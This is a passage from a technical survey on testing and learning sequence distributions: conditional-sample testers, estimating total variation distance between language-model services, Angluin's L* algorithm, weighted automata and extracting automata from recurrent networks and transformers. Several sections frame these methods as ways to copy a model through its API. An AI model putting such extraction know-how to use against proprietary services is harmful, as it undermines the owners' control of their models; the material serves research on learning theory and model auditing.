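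Tests that use a number of draws independent of N don't work with prefix conditions, because two strings that differ in their first bit share only the empty prefix, so no prefix condition can isolate them. The roughly √T draws that suffice for subcube testing are not enough either. Canonne, Ron and Servedio proved that interval testers need at least about log N/log log N draws to test uniformity. Every prefix condition is an interval, so prefix testers need at least about T/log T.

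Suppose every bit of a distribution is fair except one at a secret position, which takes one value with probability 0.75. Which value it favours depends irregularly on all the earlier bits. The distribution is at distance 0.25 from uniform, but a prefix tester can detect the bias only by drawing that bit repeatedly after the same earlier bits, so it has to search through the possible prefix lengths. A subcube tester can also fix later bits. If it fixes all bits but one, and the free bit comes before the secret position, the free bit will also be biased about half the time, because flipping it can change which value the secret bit favours.

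Estimating the probability of a single string also requires many prefix samples. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2025) shows that estimating it to within a factor of 1 ± ε, for most strings, takes about T²/ε² prefix samples, and that no method using prefix samples can do substantially better. With m draws at one position, the tester can estimate the distribution of that bit to within a KL divergence of about 1/m. KL divergence is additive, so the errors over T positions sum to T/m, which is ε² if m = T/ε². Taking m draws at each of the T positions gives the total of T²/ε². The previous best method needed about T³/ε². If the tester can condition on arbitrary subsets, the dependence on T is only logarithmic.

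### Measuring the distance between two language models

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to services that run language models. Two services can run the same weights and still produce different distributions, for example because one compresses the weights or processes requests in different batches. A customer may want to know how far apart the distributions are, which is harder to determine than whether they are equal.

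The estimator rests on the identity

TV(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over strings x drawn from P.

For the two-state HMM and the biased coin with strings of length two, only the strings 11 and 00 contribute to the sum. Each adds 0.0735, which gives the distance of 0.147 found earlier. With a logit oracle for each model, the tester can compute every ratio exactly. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality 1,060 strings give an error below 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence. Price and colleagues count three calls per token, so strings of 100 tokens take 318,000 calls in total. In general, the tester needs on the order of T/ε² calls for strings of T tokens and error ε, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

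If the services return only sampled tokens, the tester has to estimate the ratios. Price and colleagues do this with about T²K/ε² queries, where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next after any prefix. The previous bound was T³O/ε⁵. The open-weight Qwen models have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, but their developers recommend sampling from only the 20 most probable. With O = 151,643, K = 20, T = 100 and ε = 0.05, the old bound is about 5 × 10¹⁷ queries and the new one about 8 × 10⁷, before constants and logarithms. The dependence on K is unavoidable up to a logarithmic factor, but it is not known whether the number of queries must grow with T² or only with T.

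Real logits are also noisier than in the theory of a logit oracle. Price and colleagues repeatedly sent the same prefix to Qwen models and got slightly different probabilities back, especially when the server batched the request with others. The estimated distance between a model and itself can therefore be positive. Averaging repeated answers corrects this. As the number of repetitions grew, the estimated distance between two configurations that ran the same underlying code shrank towards the noise level, while the distance between two different implementations of attention settled at a positive value.

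A copier could use the same estimator to check a finished copy against the original. It works even for a copy like the repeater, for which the KL divergence is infinite.

### Missing information and missing computing power

Kakade and colleagues point out that conditional samples save data in testing and computation in learning HMMs. When a tester has too few plain samples from the hidden half, the data contain almost no evidence, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help. With noisy parity, a modest number of samples contains enough evidence, but no one knows a fast way to use it. The lower bounds for testing are therefore theorems, while the hardness of learning HMMs from plain samples depends on a conjecture.

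The testing bounds also apply to distributions of any rank, so a distribution can be easy to test but hard to copy. For example, no efficient algorithm can copy the model that writes random bits followed by a pseudorandom function of them. But a tester that fixes every bit except the last gets the same last bit every time, so a few queries are enough to show that the distribution is not uniform.

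Conditional access also does not remove every computational barrier in testing. Blanca and colleagues study antiferromagnetic Ising models, a family of distributions from physics in which neighbouring positions tend to take opposite values. They prove that when the interactions are so strong that approximate tensorization fails, no polynomial-time coordinate tester exists unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

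Learning with membership queries, where a learner can ask whether a string of its choice belongs to an unknown language, is a closer parallel to the copying theorems. *Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* (2025) suggests that subcube queries may play the same role for distributions as membership queries do in learning.

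## Membership queries and Angluin's algorithm for learning finite automata

The prefixes that solve noisy parity are specific to that problem, but in 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, a general method that learns any finite automaton by querying strings it selects. Kakade and colleagues describe their HMM algorithms as more general and more robust versions of L*.

### Automata and the two kinds of query

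A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the symbol read. It accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. Its language is the set of strings it accepts. Unlike an HMM, it involves no randomness.

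This section uses the example of an automaton that accepts a binary string if the number of 1s is divisible by three. Its three states track the number of 1s read so far, modulo three. Reading a 1 moves it to the next remainder, and reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged. Remainder 0 is both the start state and the only accepting state.

In a membership query, the learner asks whether a string it chooses belongs to the unknown language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string on which the proposal and the target disagree. The learner cannot choose which counterexample it gets. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls a teacher that answers both kinds of query a minimally adequate teacher.

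Membership queries alone can reveal very little. An automaton with 42 states can accept a single 40-bit password and reject everything else. Every query except the password itself returns "no", so in the worst case a learner needs 2⁴⁰ − 1 queries, about a trillion. If the learner can also propose an automaton and receive a counterexample, it can propose one that rejects everything, and the only counterexample is the password.

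### Why labelled examples seem not to be enough

Suppose instead that the learner receives random strings, each labelled as accepted or rejected, and has to predict the labels of new strings from the same distribution. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, derive the hardness of this task from public-key cryptography. Parity does not make it hard, because the labels contain no errors.

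In the RSA cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a number x, but only the holder of a private key is supposed to be able to decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make training data by encrypting many values of x and labelling each ciphertext with the last bit of x. By an earlier theorem, a learner that predicted this label for new ciphertexts even slightly better than chance could be used to decrypt them fully.

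The argument applies to automata only if decryption with the key is simple enough. Decrypting means raising the ciphertext to a secret power, so Kearns and Valiant add to each example the ciphertext's square, fourth power, eighth power and so on, which anyone can compute. The key holder then only has to multiply the right powers together. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this, and Pitt and Warmuth had shown that an efficient learner for automata would give an efficient learner for such formulas, so an efficient learner for automata would break RSA.

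Older results had shown that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a sample is NP-hard (recounted in Balle and Mohri, *Learning Weighted Automata*), but they left open the possibility of predicting labels well in some other way. The cryptographic result rules out every polynomial-time predictor, provided RSA is secure.

### The table of prefixes and continuations

L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a continuation, and the entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the continuation is in the language. Two prefixes that lead the target automaton to the same state have identical rows, whatever the columns, so prefixes with different rows must lead to different states.

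The table has a row for each prefix the learner has chosen and for each one-symbol extension of those prefixes. At first, the only chosen prefix and the only continuation are the empty string. *Learning Automata* (2024), a write-up of Angluin's original version, gives two conditions that the table must meet before the learner proposes an automaton.

The table is closed if the row of every extension matches the row of some chosen prefix. If an extension's row matches none of them, the target automaton has a state that no chosen prefix reaches, and the learner adds that extension to the chosen prefixes.

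The table is consistent if any two chosen prefixes with the same row still have the same row after appending any symbol to both. If appending some symbol a makes their rows differ in the column for continuation e, then the two original prefixes lead to different states. The learner adds a column for the continuation ae, which separates them.

Once both conditions hold, each distinct row among the chosen prefixes becomes a state. The row of the empty prefix is the start state, and the rows with a 1 in the column for the empty string are the accepting states. On symbol a, the automaton moves from the row of a prefix p to the row of pa. The learner proposes this automaton, and if it receives a counterexample, it adds that string and all its prefixes to the chosen prefixes.

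### A complete run

For the language "the number of 1s is divisible by three", the first table has one column.

| Prefix | Status | Empty continuation |
|---|---|---|
| empty | chosen | 1 |
| 0 | extension | 1 |
| 1 | extension | 0 |

The row of 1 does not match the row of any chosen prefix, so the table is not closed. The learner adds 1 to the chosen prefixes and queries its extensions.

| Prefix | Status | Empty continuation |
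|---|---|---|
| empty | chosen | 1 |
| 1 | chosen | 0 |
| 0 | extension | 1 |
| 10 | extension | 0 |
| 11 | extension | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent. It gives a two-state automaton in which the first 1 leads to a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves. If the target had been "an even number of 1s", the entry for 11 would have been 1 and the proposed automaton would have been correct after five membership queries. Here the proposal is wrong, and the learner receives a counterexample, say 111. It adds 11 and 111 to the chosen prefixes.

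| Prefix | Status | Empty continuation | Continuation 1 (added next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | chosen | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | chosen | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | chosen | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | chosen | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | extension | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | extension | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | extension | 0 | 1 |
| 1110 | extension | 1 | 0 |
| 1111 | extension | 0 | 0 |

With only the empty column, the table is closed but not consistent. The prefixes 1 and 11 have the same row, but adding another 1 gives 11, which the target rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The learner therefore adds the continuation 1. The chosen prefixes now have three distinct rows, with 111 sharing the row of the empty prefix, and the table is closed and consistent. The resulting automaton is correct. The run involved 14 different strings and two equivalence queries.

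### Why the algorithm stops

Distinct rows correspond to distinct states of the smallest automaton for the language, which has n states, so there are at most n distinct rows. Each repair for closedness or consistency adds a distinct row. It remains to show that a counterexample does too.

The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove this with a variant of L* that searches inside the counterexample. A chosen prefix represents each state of the proposed automaton. For a given i, the learner runs the proposed automaton on the first i symbols of the counterexample, replaces those symbols with the prefix for the state reached, and makes a membership query on the resulting string. When i is 0, that string is the counterexample itself, so the answer is the target's classification of it. When i is the full length, the string is just a chosen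 prefix. The proposed automaton classifies chosen prefixes correctly, so the answer matches its incorrect classification of the counterexample. The answer must therefore change between some i and i + 1, and binary search finds such an i.

For the counterexample 111 above, the strings for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 111, 111, 11 and 1. The answer changes between i = 1 and i = 2, because 11 and 1 lead to the same state in the proposal, but appending the counterexample's last symbol, 1, separates them. The learner adds the prefix 11 and the continuation 1, which gives it a third state without rows for 111 and its extensions.

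Each proposal therefore has more states than the last, and the learner makes at most n of them. For an alphabet of size O and counterexamples of length at most ℓ, it needs at most n log₂ ℓ + n²(1 + O) membership queries. With 100 states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the learner needs at most 100 equivalence queries and about 31,000 membership queries, although there are about 10⁴³⁰ ways to fill in the transitions and accepting states of such an automaton.

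### Random tests instead of equivalence queries

Engineers use L*-style algorithms to infer models of network protocols, passports and bank cards (Ferreira, Batz and Silva, 2026, *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata*). If the target's design is known, a program called a model checker can supply counterexamples, but there may be no way to answer an equivalence query about a sealed device.

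Angluin's substitute is to test each proposal on random labelled strings and treat any disagreement as a counterexample. Suppose the learner wants an error rate of at most ε and can accept a failure probability of δ. A proposal with a higher error rate passes q tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is below e^(−εq). If the learner tests its i-th proposal on

q = (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

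strings, that probability is at most δ/2ⁱ, and the sum over all proposals is at most δ. With ε and δ both equal to 0.01, the first proposal needs 530 strings and each later one about 70 more than the one before.

The tradeoff is that the learner may end with a wrong automaton, and the bound on its error rate holds only for the distribution that supplied the test strings. In the password example, random 40-bit strings will almost certainly not include the password, so the learner will settle on an automaton that rejects everything. That automaton is wrong on only about one string in a trillion, well within the guarantee, but it doesn't help anyone find the password. Total variation distance is similarly insensitive to errors on rare prefixes.

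With random tests, L* learns every finite automaton in polynomial time from labelled examples and membership queries. Kearns and Valiant point out that the membership queries are needed, because under their cryptographic assumptions no algorithm can do this in polynomial time from examples alone. Kakade and colleagues cite this result as one reason they tried conditional samples on HMMs.

### Typical automata without queries

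The cryptographic argument uses highly contrived automata and a highly contrived distribution of input strings. An automaton with random transitions that reads random strings might be easier to learn. Fish and Reyzin conjectured in 2017 that random automata are also hard to learn.

*Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a version of this problem. In this version, the automaton has a binary alphabet and a transition table whose entries are independent and uniformly random, but its start state and accepting states can be arbitrary. The training and test strings are uniformly random and all have the same length. The algorithm works for all but a vanishing fraction of transition tables.

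L* can test the same hidden state twice by following one prefix with two different continuations, but a learner without queries sees only random labelled strings, each of which shows one continuation from one state. Cheng recovers the missing information from averages. For a short stretch of symbols, the learner estimates the average label when one continuation follows the stretch and the average label when another does, then multiplies the two. The product describes two independent copies of the automaton that have read the same stretch, possibly from different states.

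Two copies that read the same symbols tend to merge, meaning that they reach the same state and stay together from then on. In a typical random table with n states, two copies that are still apart merge at the next symbol with probability about 1/n. Lengthening the stretch by one symbol therefore shrinks the contribution of unmerged pairs by a factor x that the learner can estimate. If J and J′ are the averages of the products before and after this lengthening, then

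(J′ − xJ) / (1 − x)

cancels the unmerged pairs almost completely. What is left is the average product for two continuations from the same state.

The algorithm is polynomial only in the formal sense. In a simpler version, with accepting states chosen by coin flips and strings of length n, the size of the first batch of data is on the order of n^573,722, ignoring logarithmic factors. By contrast, L* needs at most one membership query per table entry and works for every automaton, typical or not.

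*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a negative result for another random family. A semiautomaton has states and transitions but no fixed start state or accepting states, and the task is to predict the final state from the start state and the string. In this family, each symbol either swaps two particular states or does nothing, depending on a coin flip made when the semiautomaton is built. If two members start in the same random state and read the same random string of T symbols, the probability that they agree on the final state is within (1 − 1/(2N))ᵀ of 1/N, where N is the number of states. For ten states and 1,000 symbols, the probability is within 10⁻²² of 1/10, so the members look almost unrelated.

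Learners that use only statistical queries, which return approximate averages over the data, therefore fail unless they make a superpolynomial number of queries or get extremely precise answers. Other algorithms may still succeed, just as Gaussian elimination easily solves noise-free parity, which is also hard for statistical queries. The result is compatible with Cheng's because Cheng's method depends on merging, and swaps never send two different states to the same one, so copies that start in different states never merge. The family also needs an alphabet that grows roughly as N³, while Cheng's automata have two symbols.

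### From distinct rows to independent rows

L* stores one prefix for every distinct row, so it cannot work for a function with infinitely many distinct rows. One example is the function f that counts the 1s in a binary string. The table for f contains numbers instead of yes-or-no answers.

| Prefix | Empty continuation | Continuation 1 | Continuation 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
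| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each additional 1 in the prefix gives a new row, so no finite automaton can have a state for each one. But every row is a linear combination of the first two (the third, for example, is twice the second minus the first), so a learner that can add and rescale rows needs only those two.

A weighted automaton works in this way. It has a row vector of starting weights α, a square matrix A for each symbol and a column vector of final weights β, and it assigns to a string x₁…x_k the number

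f(x₁…x_k) = α · A(x₁) ⋯ A(x_k) · β.

For the counting function, the current vector holds the coefficients of the first two rows. It starts at (1, 0). Reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, and reading a 1 sends (a, b) to (−b, a + 2b), because it turns the first row into the second and the second into the third. The final weights are 0 and 1, the values of f on the two prefixes. Reading 111 takes the vector through (0, 1) and (−1, 2) to (−2, 3), which gives the correct count of 3. The negative coordinates show that the vector's entries need not be probabilities of being in a state.

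An HMM is also a weighted automaton. Its start probabilities are the starting weights, each symbol's matrix combines emission and state transition probabilities, and the final weights are all 1. It assigns each string the probability that the output begins with that string.

The Hankel matrix of f is the infinite table with entry f(uv) for every prefix u and continuation v. A theorem of Fliess, which Balle and Mohri prove in their survey, states that a weighted automaton can compute f if and only if this matrix has finite rank, and that the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank. The rank cannot exceed the number of states because the formula above writes f(uv) as the product of a vector that depends on u and a vector that depends on v. Conversely, one can build an automaton with as many states as the rank by picking a basis and writing each extended row or column in terms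 of it, as in the counting example. Schützenberger had earlier shown how to reduce any weighted automaton to the smallest equivalent one.

To learn f, the learner needs membership queries, which return the value f(x), and equivalence queries as before. *Learning Behaviors of Automata from Multiplicity and Equivalence Queries* (Bergadano and Varricchio, 1996) gives an algorithm for rational weights that runs in time polynomial in the size of the automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. *Learning functions represented as multiplicity automata* (Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues, 2000) uses the link between states and rank to obtain a simpler algorithm that needs less time and fewer queries.

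The learner now keeps equal numbers of prefixes and continuations, chosen so that the prefixes' rows are linearly independent rather than merely distinct, and writes the row of each extension as a linear combination of those rows. Searching a counterexample still finds an extension whose row the current combination gets wrong on some continuation. Adding that extension and continuation to the table raises its rank by one. The learner therefore makes at most one more proposal than the rank of the Hankel matrix, even if its first proposal is that f is zero everywhere.

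The method needs subtraction and division, so it doesn't work for every kind of weight. *Learning Weighted Automata over Number Rings, Concretely and Categorically* (Aristote, van Gool and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for weights in number rings, which generalise the integers and where division often fails. The automaton it produces may have one more state than necessary. Shortest-path problems combine weights by taking minimums and sums, so even subtraction is missing. For these, Ferreira and colleagues use a constraint solver to search for the smallest automaton that fits the observed values. This search succeeds on many examples, but nobody knows whether an algorithm exists that always finishes.

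For a language model, f(x) is a probability, and a query that returns it is a call to the exact probability oracle. A learner that can only sample continuations has to fill the table with estimates. Small random errors in these estimates almost always make dependent rows look independent, so the learner can't find the rank by checking whether one row is an exact combination of others.

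## Extracting automata from trained neural networks

L* needs answers to queries about strings, which a trained neural network can provide. Researchers have used L* to extract automata from networks since 2017, mostly to find out what a network has learned, but a sufficiently accurate automaton is also a copy of the network. Some of their methods read the network's internal state, while others use only its outputs, which are all that someone copying a network through an API can see.

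### Recurrent networks as teachers

A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its hidden state, a vector of numbers, after each symbol. If a classifier accepts or rejects the string based on the final vector, the network works like an automaton that may have infinitely many states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) ran L* on such networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*.

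The extraction method answers a membership query by running the network on the string. Exact equivalence queries are probably intractable, so the method compares the automaton L* proposes with a rougher one built from the network's hidden states. To build the rougher automaton, it divides the space of hidden states into cells and treats each cell as one state, using the first hidden state found in the cell to determine its transitions. It then compares the two automata by exploring them side by side.

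If the network and the proposal classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. The search may also find two strings that share a cell but lead to different states of the proposal. Some continuation separates those two states, so the algorithm appends it to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network and the proposal classify either result differently, that result is a counterexample. If not, the cell contains hidden states that behave differently, so the algorithm splits it and restarts the search.

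Suppose a network has learned the language "the number of 1s is divisible by three", and L* proposes the two-state automaton from the earlier run, in which the first 1 leads to permanent rejection. At first the empty string and 1 share the only cell, but the proposal accepts the empty string and rejects 1. The network classifies both strings as the proposal does, so the algorithm splits the cell. If 11 now shares a cell with 1, the search stops and accepts the wrong automaton. If 11 has its own cell, the search continues to 111, which the network accepts and the proposal rejects. To avoid stopping too early, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, with up to 1,024 cells.

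Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. But even if the two automata agree, the network may differ from both.

The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of small binary languages. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random automata with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, they recovered exactly the right language for 36 of them. A 1996 method that cuts each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals in advance often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

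### What access to hidden states adds

Weiss and colleagues also tried answering equivalence queries with random test strings, which requires only the network's outputs. Comparing the two methods gives an idea of what someone copying a model through an API loses by not having access to its internals.

One test language consisted of balanced parentheses mixed with lowercase letters, an alphabet of 28 symbols. No finite automaton recognises it, because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep, but L* learned about one more level of nesting from each counterexample. In 400 seconds, the search through hidden states reached depth 8 on both networks. Random testing reached depths 2 and 3, since random strings rarely contain deep, balanced nesting.

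Another network was trained to recognize simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The search found within seconds that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign, while random testing found no errors in 400 seconds.

Finding errors was easier than copying this network. After about three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Two other networks with perfect test scores, trained on simple languages, yielded automata with 118 and 441 states. These automata matched the networks almost perfectly on the strings tested. They are large partly because a faithful copy has to reproduce the networks' mistakes.

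### Automata that predict the next token

A language model outputs probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting a string. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to extract probabilistic deterministic automata. Each state of such an automaton has a distribution over next tokens, and each token leads from a given state to exactly one next state.

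Each entry in the table is now the probability of the continuation's last token, given the prefix and the rest of the continuation. If it were the probability of the whole continuation, it would be close to zero whenever the continuation was long, and all prefixes would look alike.

Comparing rows exactly would produce far too many states. In the two-state HMM of the running example, each additional 1 at the start of a string slightly changes the chance of another 1, so an exact deterministic automaton would need infinitely many states. The 2019 method therefore treats two rows as similar if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1.

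This similarity is not transitive. In the HMM, the chance of a 1 is 0.55 at the start, 0.60 after 01 and 0.68 after 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the row for 01 is similar to the other two rows on this entry, but those two are not similar to each other. The algorithm has to group 01 with one of them or leave it by itself. It starts with a rough grouping and splits groups until all rows within a group are similar and each token takes the whole group to a single next group. Different groupings can satisfy these conditions, so the table does not determine a unique automaton.

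Rounding the probabilities would make similarity transitive, but it would also separate nearly equal values on either side of a rounding boundary. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) instead uses congruences, which are transitive relations that still hold when the same symbol is appended to both prefixes. Its algorithm finds the resulting automaton whenever the congruence divides the prefixes into finitely many groups.

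The 2019 method needs only the network's outputs, and it answers equivalence queries by sampling strings from both the network and the proposed automaton. Weiss and colleagues assume that the learner can see exact probabilities. A learner with only the conditional sampling oracle could estimate them from repeated draws, because each is a next-token probability after a string that the learner can send as a prefix.

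An automaton that passes every equivalence test may still be far from the network in total variation distance. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 count as similar at a tolerance of 0.1, but the total variation distance between their distributions over 100 tosses is nearly 0.7.

Weiss and colleagues compared their method with spectral extraction and with n-gram tables, which predict the next symbol from at most the five symbols before it. They trained the networks on artificial languages and on data from SPiCe, a next-symbol prediction competition. The table gives the percentage of positions at which the copy's most likely next symbol differed from the network's.

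| Training data | Symbols | Probabilistic automaton | Spectral automaton | n-gram table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of nine states | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| SPiCe 2, synthetic | 10 | 8.0 | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| SPiCe 4, letters of English verbs | 33 | 30.1 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 28.5 |

The probabilistic automaton recovered the nine-state cycle exactly, which no n-gram table can do because the cycle requires unlimited memory of past symbols. On SPiCe 4 and 6, however, it reached its limit of about 5,000 states and did much worse than n-gram tables built from five million plain samples of the network's output, with no chosen prefixes. Simple counting copied the network's top predictions better when the text depended mostly on the last few symbols.

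### Spectral extraction

Spectral methods use linear relations between rows of the Hankel matrix, so they don't have to decide which rows to merge. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, use only the network's outputs, without equivalence queries. They choose several hundred prefixes and continuations at random and query the probability of every combination, which fills a finite block of the matrix. They also query each combination with every possible symbol inserted between the prefix and the continuation. A singular value decomposition truncated at a chosen rank then gives a weighted automaton with that many states. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang's algorithm is much the same, but it estimates the probabilities from sample frequencies.

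Ayache and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks trained on 48 synthetic problems with 4 to 23 symbols. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the test strings higher probability. Automata with ranks of at most 100 came close to the networks' perplexity on all but two problems.

This measure makes the copies look better than they are, because it gives little weight to improbable strings. On one problem, the best perplexity ratio between network and automaton was 0.94, where 1 means equally good, but the best score for ranking the five most likely next symbols was only 0.49 out of 1. The automaton with the best ratio also gave negative "probabilities" to 31 per cent of the test strings. Such an automaton does not define a probability distribution, so a copier can't sample from it without first correcting it.

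The truncated decomposition also may not give the best automaton of its size. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) shows how to come close to the best one for a black-box model, but only in a very limited setting and with error measured by the spectral norm of the Hankel matrix.

In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) extract weighted automata using L*-style counterexamples. Their method needs access to the network's hidden states. It learns a map from these to the automaton's state vectors and uses it to find strings unlike those already tested. They compared it with an exhaustive search through short strings, which uses only the network's outputs. On networks trained with uniformly random strings, the two methods took about the same time and were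 about equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hidden states helped more when the training data excluded certain patterns. Extraction took about five minutes with 4 symbols and 10 states, but often came close to the 10,000-second limit with 15 symbols.

### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no single hidden state that it updates from one token to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's answers and its final internal vector, then apply the 2017 method to that network. Their method needs access to the internal vector, although they call the transformer a black box. They tested it on small encoder transformers, which classify whole strings.

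When a transformer had fully learned a language, the extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string. The transformer did no better than chance at recognising binary numbers divisible by three, a task that needs only a three-state automaton. The automaton extracted in that case had about 30 states and agreed with the transformer on 69 per cent of strings. Zhang and colleagues take its size as evidence that the transformer memorised its training data. But the imitator agreed with the transformer on only 65 per cent of strings, so some of those states may reflect the imitator's errors.

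da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, need only accept-or-reject answers. They extract visibly pushdown grammars, which can describe balanced brackets at any depth, and replace equivalence queries with random tests, as Angluin did. An earlier version of the algorithm treated every string with unmatched brackets as rejected without querying the network. On a transformer trained on balanced brackets, that version produced an automaton with 2 states. When da Silva and Yovine queried the unmatched strings too, the number rose to 53, because the transformer wrongly accepted some of them. The two versions still gave grammars that agreed on every well-formed string tested. A copier who queries only well-formed inputs would miss this behaviour completely.

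In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) study decoder-only transformers, the type used in chatbots, but with only one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors, one per token so far, with weights that depend on the newest token. Agarwal and colleagues first compute this average with a recurrent network that keeps running totals. They then fill a Hankel matrix with the outputs for all prefixes and continuations up to a length θ, and apply the spectral method.

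The recurrent network is flawed because its running totals use weights that depend on the last token, which it has not yet read. For one layer, running a separate copy for each possible last token would fix this. The extraction does not depend on the recurrent network, because the spectral step uses only outputs, which could come directly from the transformer.

If the matrix has rank r, the resulting automaton has r states and is exact for strings up to length θ. If the matrix is only close to rank r, the error on each string is at most a polynomial factor times the matrix's distance from rank r, but small errors on individual strings can add up to a large total variation distance. The matrix also grows exponentially with θ, and has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2. Agarwal and colleagues do not show that the rank is small, and they did not test the method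 on real transformers.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) treats each step of an AI agent's work as one symbol, which keeps the alphabet small. It uses only recorded runs, without queries, to build compact automata that show which steps follow which. These automata can predict an agent's next step or a coming failure, but they do not reproduce the text the agent writes.

### Large alphabets and long memory

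The largest alphabet in the recurrent-network experiments above had 60 symbols. L*'s table has a row for every one-symbol extension of each chosen prefix, so 100 prefixes and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens give five million rows. The learner needs at least one call per row, even with a logit oracle. Spectral extraction with 800 prefixes, 800 continuations and the same vocabulary would require about 32 billion string probabilities.

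Long memory is a separate problem for deterministic automata. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits, then a random position from 1 to 20, then the bit at that position. After the first 20 bits, a deterministic automaton needs a different state for each of the 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible strings. A tolerance of 0.1 doesn't help, because any two of these strings lead to opposite predictions for at least one position. A weighted automaton needs only 21 numbers at that point, one for each bit plus a constant, because the probability of each continuation is a linear function of these numbers.

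## The rank of a distribution and how a few prefixes can represent it

In the example of 20 random bits followed by a random position, every continuation distribution is a linear combination of the same 21 continuation distributions, so 21 numbers can summarise each prefix. The rank of a distribution is the smallest number of prefixes whose continuation distributions can be combined in this way to produce all the others.

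### The matrix of continuation probabilities

Each prefix length t below T gives a matrix with a row for each prefix h, a column for each continuation f of the remaining T − t symbols, and entries p(f | h). The rank of a matrix is its largest number of linearly independent rows, and the rank of the distribution is the largest rank among these matrices. Liu and Moitra use this definition. Kakade and colleagues also include columns for shorter continuations, but each of these is a sum of full-length columns, so the rank stays the same.

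For strings of four symbols from the two-state HMM of the running example, the matrix for t = 2 is as follows.

| Prefix | Continuation 11 | Continuation 10 | Continuation 01 | Continuation 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.207 | 0.151 | 0.228 | 0.414 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.207 | 0.361 |
| 01 | 0.421 | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.195 | 0.126 | 0.152 |

The matrix has rank 2 because its four rows are different mixtures of the same two distributions. If the next hidden state is A, the continuations have probabilities 0.684, 0.216, 0.076 and 0.024. If it is B, they have probabilities 0.068, 0.132, 0.272 and 0.528. After the prefixes 00, 10, 01 and 11, the next hidden state is A with probability 0.226, 0.331, 0.572 and 0.746. The row for 01, for example, is 0.572 times the first distribution plus 0.428 times the second.

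The biased coin has rank 1 because its continuations do not depend on the prefix, so all rows are the same. At the other extreme, the matrix halfway through a 100-bit string has 2⁵⁰ rows and 2⁵⁰ columns, so its rank can be as high as 2⁵⁰.

### Rank and the number of hidden states

An HMM with S hidden states has rank at most S. Once the next hidden state s is known, the prefix gives no further information about the continuation, so

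p(f | h) = Σ p(s | h) · p(f | s), summed over the hidden states s.

By this formula, the matrix is the product of a matrix with S columns, which contains the probabilities p(s | h), and a matrix with S rows, which contains the probabilities p(f | s). Its rank is therefore at most S.

The rank can be much smaller than S. The HMM for noisy parity with 100 random bits has 404 states, but for prefixes of a given length, the distribution of the continuation depends only on the parity of the prefix's secret bits. Each matrix therefore has at most two different rows, and the distribution has rank 2. Most of this gap arises because the hidden states must also encode the position, while the definition uses a separate matrix for each prefix length. Golowich and colleagues put prefixes of all lengths into one matrix, so their bound for noisy parity is 2T. Kakade and colleagues give the same figure.

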